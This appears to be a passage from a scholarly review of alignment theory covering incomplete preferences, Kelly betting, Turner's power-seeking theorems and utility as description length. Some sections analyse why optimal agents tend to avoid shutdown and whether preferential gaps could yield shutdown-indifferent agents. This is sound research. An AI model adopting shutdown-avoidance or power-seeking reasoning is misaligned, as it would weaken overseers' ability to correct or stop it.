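The proof involves no trades or adversaries, so it answers the complaint that nobody money-pumps AI systems. But the proof fails if the agent cannot observe the whole state. And if earlier steps can also have value, every policy is optimal for some nontrivial set of values. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) argues that an agent may well have preferences about its own actions, and that such agents can in theory be as competitive as those that care only about profit. If so, competition for profit need not eliminate them.

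### Committees instead of single agents

*Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that a financial market generally does not act like a single expected utility maximizer, even though markets are Wentworth's standard example of a system that avoids dominated strategies. Wentworth linked this to what economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent.

Suppose Ann puts all her money into gold and Bob puts all his into shares. One day both assets cost 1 per unit, Ann has 80 and Bob has 20, so together they hold 80 gold and 20 shares. On another day gold still costs 1 but shares cost 2, Ann has 24 and Bob has 96, so they hold 24 gold and 48 shares. A single investor making these choices must consider the second portfolio at least as good as the first, because both cost 120 on the second day. But the investor must also consider the first portfolio better, because the second would have cost only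 72 of the 100 available on the first day. No utility function over portfolios can satisfy both conditions. The pair's choices depend on how the money is divided between them, which is an internal state that nobody can bet on.

A commenter on *Why Subagents?* who had searched the economics literature found no general proof that markets lack a utility function. Cases like Ann and Bob's are easy to construct, but they do not show how common the failure is. (A market of Kelly bettors, for example, does act like a single expected utility maximizer.)

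Wentworth proposed describing such systems as committees, which accept a change only if no member loses. Suppose a committee has two members, whose utilities for three options are *A* = (0, 2), *A*-minus = (0, 1) and *B* = (2, 0). It will swap *A*-minus for *A*, but not *A* for *B*, because the second member would lose 2. Refusing that swap protects the committee from ending up worse off than it started. An agent that accepted any swap between options it could not rank might go from *A* to *B* and then from *B* to *A*-minus, which is worse than *A*.

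Any preferences over finitely many options can be reproduced by a committee, as long as they contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences. To include hidden state, one can treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate options. Nobody can trade one past for another, which fits well with the committee's tendency to keep its current option.

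A reader objected that people who talk about subagents usually mean real parts of a mind, not just incomplete preferences. Wentworth conjectured that evolution connects the two. If an organism is built from subagents, it is still a committee after a mutation alters one of them, so it still wastes nothing. If an organism merely happens to behave like a committee, most mutations would stop it from behaving like one. The idea is plausible, but nobody has turned it into a theorem.

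The argument so far involves no uncertainty, and the catalogue's version with probabilities remains a conjecture. The closest established result is in Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences*, which removes completeness from a standard set of axioms that combines lotteries with uncertain events. The resulting preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities, but in some of them the value of an outcome may depend on which event occurs. Nau needed a stronger axiom to get a set of ordinary pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function. This result starts from axioms about preferences, so it does not show that other strategies are dominated.

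### Must preferences be complete?

The committee violates completeness because it neither ranks *A* and *B* nor is indifferent between them. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap* and distinguishes it from indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may remain undecided even if the egg comes with a dollar.

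The standard money pump against gaps takes an agent from *A* to *B* to *A*-minus. Thornley responds with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that has given up *A* for *B* will then refuse *A*-minus. If the agent knows what trades are coming, can plan ahead and has transitive preferences, the policy protects it from every such pump without making it act against any preference. But the agent has to remember what it turned down, so it needs the internal state that the classical theorems exclude.

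Wentworth's committee avoids this pump but can fail in the opposite way, by missing an improvement. If an option *A*-plus = (0, 3) is available only to someone who already holds *B*, the committee refuses to swap *A* for *B* and so never gets *A*-plus. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell retracted the 2019 claim that incomplete preferences need not be dominated, crediting the counterargument to Nate Soares, another alignment researcher. They argued that subagents would sign contracts that complete their joint preferences.

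Their example is two people sharing a pizza. David's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 1, 2 and 3, and John's are 2, 3 and 1. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and get at most one offer to swap. If they start with mushroom, they have a 20% chance of being offered anchovy, and if they start with anchovy, a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, David's average utility would fall from 2 to 1.95. But if John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 0.4, the chance of ending with anchovy stays at 50%, while the chance of mushroom falls to 40% and the chance of pepperoni rises from zero to 10%. David's average utility then rises from 2 to 2.1, and John's from 1.5 to 1.6.

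Wentworth and Lorell argued that such a contract is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. If no such trio exists, the preferences already amount to a utility function, so preferences that nobody has reason to renegotiate belong to a utility maximizer. They acknowledged that John and David might disagree about which offers to expect, and that it is odd for people to ignore the future when trading but consider it when signing contracts. Contracts also have transaction costs, and bargainers with private information sometimes miss deals that would benefit both.

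Thornley replied that the argument covers only agents that veto one trade at a time. An agent that foresees *A*-plus will accept *B* to reach it, so a contract wouldn't improve the outcome. Without that foresight, the agent won't notice the loss and so has no reason to change. The argument could still apply when a far-sighted designer, or a training process, sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but even then completing the preferences may not help. If the agent is equally likely to miss an improvement by choosing *A* as by choosing *B*, committing it to one of them still leaves it missing an improvement half the time.

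Sami Petersen formalized the case for gaps in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, the agent considers the plans it finds acceptable and excludes any that are worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. He proved that such an agent neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, even under uncertainty. He also asked whether a long series of choices would fill the gaps. If the agent can't compare hay with water, it can come to reject a small bale because it once turned down a larger one, but it can still choose either the best hay or the best water, however many decisions it faces.

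The dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley hopes to use gaps to build agents that don't resist being shut down. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts just as if its preferences were complete. If the plan involves keeping the shutdown button unpressed, the agent may work to keep it that way. Petersen answered that the plans acceptable at the start reveal a gap. That is true of the agent's preferences, but it does not fully answer the objection, which concerns the agent's later behaviour.

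Thornley and Petersen therefore deny that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with such preferences would not keep them if it could make commitments. The 2024 theorem does not settle the matter, because its agent that always stays put behaves like a committee whose members disagree about every pair of states. The theorem rules out a single set of nontrivial values for that agent, but no other policy is better for every member. The contract argument is strongest as a prediction about selection when the systems are short-sighted and the selection process rewards overall results. It gives much less reason to expect complete preferences in agents that plan ahead.

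Even an agent with gaps in its preferences can be required to prefer one gamble to another. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that one must prefer the left box because it offers the same chances of better prizes, even though the dollar would not settle the choice between egg and album if one knew how the coin fell. A committee whose members maximize expected utility would agree, since the dollar raises the left box's expected utility for every member who values it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further than defending gaps and argue that maximizing expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. They suggest building AI tools whose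 preferences are coherent only within a limited setting.

Tests of language models give some evidence about what training produces. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) had models choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. The larger models were more consistent and had fewer circular preferences. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences models express can change considerably with the format of the question. Forced choices also cannot distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences, because the model has to pick an outcome either way. Thornley's test could distinguish them by adding a small bonus to one outcome and checking whether the model then reliably chooses it.

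## Kelly betting, power-seeking and description length

Unlike coherence theorems, which don't specify what an agent wants, the Kelly criterion picks out one utility function, the logarithm of wealth. It implies that agents who bet as if they maximized this function will almost certainly end up richer than agents who bet differently.

### How much to stake

Suppose someone can bet again and again, at even money, on an event with probability 0.6. They stake the same fraction *f* of their wealth each time, so a win multiplies their wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. In the long run they win about 60% of the bets, and the logarithm of their wealth grows per bet by about

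0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

The slope of this expression is 0.6/(1 + *f*) − 0.4/(1 − *f*), which is zero at *f* = 0.2. So a Kelly bettor stakes 20% of their wealth on each bet, and their log wealth grows by about 0.020 per bet on average. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) gives the general formula for this fraction as (*bp* − (1 − *p*))/*b*, for a bet that wins *b* times the stake with probability *p*.

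The table compares four bettors who each start with 1 and make 100 bets.

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 50% | −0.034 | 0.03 | 13,800 |
| 100% | Ruin at the first loss | 0 | 83 million |

Staking half raises expected wealth by 10% per bet, against 4% for the Kelly bettor, but it shrinks typical wealth. The high average comes from a few very lucky runs. Over 100 bets, someone who stakes half needs at least 64 wins to make a profit, which has a probability of about 24%, and at least 68 to overtake the Kelly bettor, which has a probability of about 6%. Over 1,000 bets, the chance of overtaking is less than one in a million.

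The theorem extends this to infinitely many bets. By the law of large numbers, the average growth of log wealth approaches its expected value, so with probability 1 no other strategy has a higher long-run growth rate. The result requires independent bets and bettors who know the probabilities, reinvest their winnings and can stake any fraction of their wealth.

### Who ends up with the wealth

Wentworth found this result especially interesting because it is directly about selection. It predicts who will end up with the wealth and gives no reason why anyone *ought* to want log wealth.

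The economist Paul Samuelson argued in the 1970s that Kelly betting is not best for everyone with a long horizon, even though a Kelly bettor will almost certainly finish ahead. Someone whose utility is −1/wealth does best to stake about 10% of their wealth each time, whether they face one bet or a million. Someone whose utility is wealth itself does best to stake everything, although this will almost certainly ruin them. Samuelson's objection doesn't apply to Wentworth's reading, which is a prediction about selection and not a recommendation. But the last column of the table shows that the prediction depends on what the selection process adds up.

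Natural selection favours Kelly betting only to the extent that members of a lineage share their luck. Suppose a type of organism multiplies by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.5 in a bad one, with the same probabilities as before. If each year is good or bad for the whole population, the type shrinks in the long run, like the bettor who stakes half. If each organism has its own luck, good and bad years average out within the population, and a large population grows by close to 10% per generation. It then outgrows a type that plays the Kelly strategy, which grows by 4%.

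In a financial market, the traders set the odds. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save the same share of their wealth, the market favours those who have correct beliefs and invest as Kelly bettors would. A trader with correct beliefs but a different utility function can lose out to one with wrong beliefs whose investments happen to be closer to the Kelly bettor's.

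In 2006 they let traders choose how much to save, and the advantage of log utility disappeared. If traders can bet on every event and the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, attitudes to risk do not affect who survives, since a cautious trader can make up for slower-growing investments by saving more. Under these conditions, the traders with the most accurate beliefs survive among those who are equally patient. If there are events on which nobody can bet, a trader with wrong beliefs may drive out one with correct beliefs, for instance because the mistake leads them to save more. Markets therefore select for accurate beliefs under broader conditions than they select for log utility.

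### A market of Kelly bettors

A market of Kelly bettors acts like a single expected utility maximizer, though markets generally do not. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider a market in tickets that pay 1 if an event occurs, and assume that traders take the price as given and do not treat it as evidence. Supply then equals demand when the price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' probabilities.

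Suppose two bettors have 0.5 each. The first believes that the event has probability 0.8, and the second believes that it has probability 0.4. The price is 0.6. The first bettor stakes half their wealth on the event, and the second stakes a third of theirs against it. If the event occurs, the second bettor's stake of 0.167 goes to the first, who now has two thirds of the money. Neither has changed their mind, but the price for an independent repeat is now 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.667.

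A single Bayesian who started with equal confidence in the two views would reach the same answer. The event is twice as likely on the first view, so the posterior is two thirds for the first and one third for the second. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the match is exact for any number of bettors, because each bet multiplies a bettor's wealth by the same factor that Bayes' rule applies to the probability of their view. They simulated 100 bettors with randomly chosen, fixed beliefs. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth closely followed the posterior of a Bayesian who began by treating all probabilities of the event as equally plausible.

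This market has a more explicit world model than the three-position switch that satisfied the Gooder Regulator Theorem. Anyone who knows what each bettor believes can read the posterior from the bettors' bank balances.

The market also performs well when all its members are wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues score forecasts by adding up −ln of the probability given to each actual outcome, so lower scores are better. A bettor who starts with share *w* of the wealth can beat the market's total score by at most ln(1/*w*), even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, because beating the market increases the bettor's share, which can't exceed 1. With two equally rich bettors, the limit is ln 2 (about 0.69), however many rounds they play.

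Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. This is equivalent to staking the full Kelly amount using a probability between their own estimate and the market price. In a simulation where everyone staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price overreacted to recent events, so the market no longer behaved like the ideal Bayesian.

### Power-seeking

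Turner's theorems concern actions that are optimal for most goals. Suppose an agent can go left to an end state *A*, where it stays forever, or right to a junction, where it chooses among three end states *B*, *C* and *D*. It maximizes its average reward over the long run, so only the end state matters. If we draw the rewards of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

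In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a more general result that does not require independent rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. *A* gets the highest reward in only six of these, so going right is optimal in the other 18. The general proof pairs up assignments. Whenever going left is best, swapping the rewards of *A* and *B* makes going right best, so left can never be best in a majority of assignments. Roughly, this works whenever the long-run possibilities after one action include a relabelled copy of those after the other.

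Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a position as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best reward an agent could obtain from it. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *A* has a power of 0.5 and the junction has a power of 0.75. Being shut down is often an end state like *A*, so under most reward functions an agent does better by avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, they show that staying alive tends to be optimal even for reward functions unrelated to the game's score.

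These theorems take the agent's goal as given and describe the best way to pursue it, so they are not selection theorems, which compare the agents that survive a selection process with those it discards. Wentworth became interested in them because the coherence theorems need something like money.

### A measuring stick for utility

In 2022 Wentworth called this need the measuring stick problem. Money works as a measuring stick because amounts of it add up across decisions and, all else equal, more is better. He asked how to recognize such a resource in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics. A resource useful for most goals is a natural candidate, since an agent that wastes it will probably be bad at achieving any goal. Wentworth admitted this was an intuition, not a mathematical argument. A reader added that resources help an agent only if it controls them, because they do harm in an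 enemy's hands.

Turner's power does not add up the way money does, so it is not yet a measuring stick. With the evenly spread rewards above, a position that leads to one end state has a power of 0.5, one that leads to two has 0.67, and one that leads to three has 0.75. The second end state adds 0.17 and the third only 0.08. Power also depends on the distribution of rewards, whereas ten dollars is the same amount of money whoever holds it.

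Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, identifies a further obstacle. He studies agents that maximize expected utility in finite decision problems, with randomly generated utilities that favour no outcome in advance. If one choice leaves open every gamble that another does, plus more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If that choice extends the available gambles in every direction, the agent will almost surely take it. This supports the idea that survival and free information are useful for most goals.

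But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. A natural extension is to count one position as more powerful than another if it offers a relabelled copy of the other's gambles plus others. Tarsney shows that such a position need not attract more agents. Suppose the first choice gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent pick between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second choice offers a relabelled copy of the first and an extra gamble, but only agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1 would pick the extra gamble, and they would have made the second choice without it. Each choice therefore attracts half the agents.

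Tarsney also proves that no measure of power that predicts behaviour in this way can rank every pair of options. Preferences derived from such a measure will therefore have gaps. Tarsney thinks power is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control.

### Do the theorems predict what trained agents do?

Turner and colleagues assumed optimal agents, though they noted that trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found that the result depends instead on the decision procedure being *retargetable*, meaning that changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the example above, an agent that always seeks the *lowest* reward also goes right three times out of four. A training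 process can be retargetable too, since changing the reward function changes which agent it produces. This brings the result closer to a selection theorem, but one still has to show that a given process is retargetable in the required way. For instance, training might get stuck early under almost any reward function and produce an agent that makes no plans.

The other main difficulty is that, in saying "most", Turner and colleagues count every permutation of the rewards equally. They acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others because designers try to choose good reward functions. If designers succeed nine times out of ten in giving *A* the highest reward, the agent should go left at least nine times out of ten.

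The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If ten such states replace *A*, going left becomes optimal with probability 10/13, or about 77%. Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want. This seems to me the most damaging objection to treating 3/4 as a forecast, though it does not refute the theorem.

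Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent seeks power in Turner's sense whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to help people or save whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but their theorems do not cover this.

Turner still likes the first paper's theorems and thinks they are informative about agents that choose actions for their consequences. But he now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment, and he says the paper wrongly treats reward as what a trained agent pursues. Reward changes a network during training, and the resulting network may pursue something else.

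### Description length

The catalogue's last entry translates utility into code lengths. An efficient code uses short strings for common messages and long strings for rare ones. In Morse code, "e" is a single dot and "q" takes four symbols. The ideal length for an outcome of probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits.

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, assigns each outcome *x* a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility:

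P(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of 2^*u*(*x*) over all outcomes. The ideal code length is then log₂ *Z* − *u*(*x*), so each extra unit of utility saves one bit. Suppose a builder assigns utility 2 to a finished house, 1 to a half-built one and 0 to a pile of timber. The sum is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability in the code's model | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
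| Finished house | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 |
| Half-built house | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| Pile of timber | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 |

The expected code length of any plan is 2.81 minus its expected utility, so the plan with the highest expected utility has the shortest expected description. The code stays fixed, and the builder shortens the description by changing the world.

Wentworth interprets this as making the world look like the code's model, but that works only if the entropy of the outcome is fixed. The expected code length is the sum of this entropy and a measure of how far the outcome's distribution is from the model's. A builder who matched the model exactly would finish the house only four times in seven, with an expected code length of 1.38 bits. Always finishing it reduces the expected code length to 0.81 bits, although this distribution is further from the model. Wentworth shows that one can always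 fix the entropy by adding irrelevant random variables to the description of the world.

The number of bits saved is also partly arbitrary. Doubling every utility leaves the builder's preferences unchanged but changes the code lengths to 0.39, 2.39 and 4.39. The commenter localdeity raised a related problem with using compression to measure effort. Filling the top row of a set of shelves with heavy rocks takes more work than filling the bottom row, but narrows down the rocks' positions exactly as much. Wentworth replied that the energy could have been used to achieve something elsewhere, so a full account must include the rest of the world. This leads back to the search for a general resource, and he suggested that negentropy, roughly how far entropy is below its maximum, might replace money.

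Others had already connected utility with information. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) treated the resources used to find a good action as information costs. Another commenter showed that Wentworth's expression also appears in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, with a second term that rewards gaining information.

Wentworth called the equivalence a "very weak" selection theorem because it rules out almost nothing. It holds for any utility function for which the sum *Z* is finite, and he extended it to others by comparing code lengths instead of calculating them. Since any behaviour maximizes some utility function over complete histories, any behaviour also minimizes description length under some code. The robot that twitches for ever minimizes it under a code that gives the robot's own history the shortest string. The result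 does not require an agent, so it can also describe the selection process itself, with a code that gives the shortest strings to the designs the process favours.

Wentworth valued the result mainly as a way to apply information theory to goals. In his follow-up post, he noted that it lets goals concern anything in an agent's world model, including things nobody can bet on, and hoped that it could contribute to a real selection theorem. Thomas Kwa later offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof of one such theorem. The theorem would show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process.
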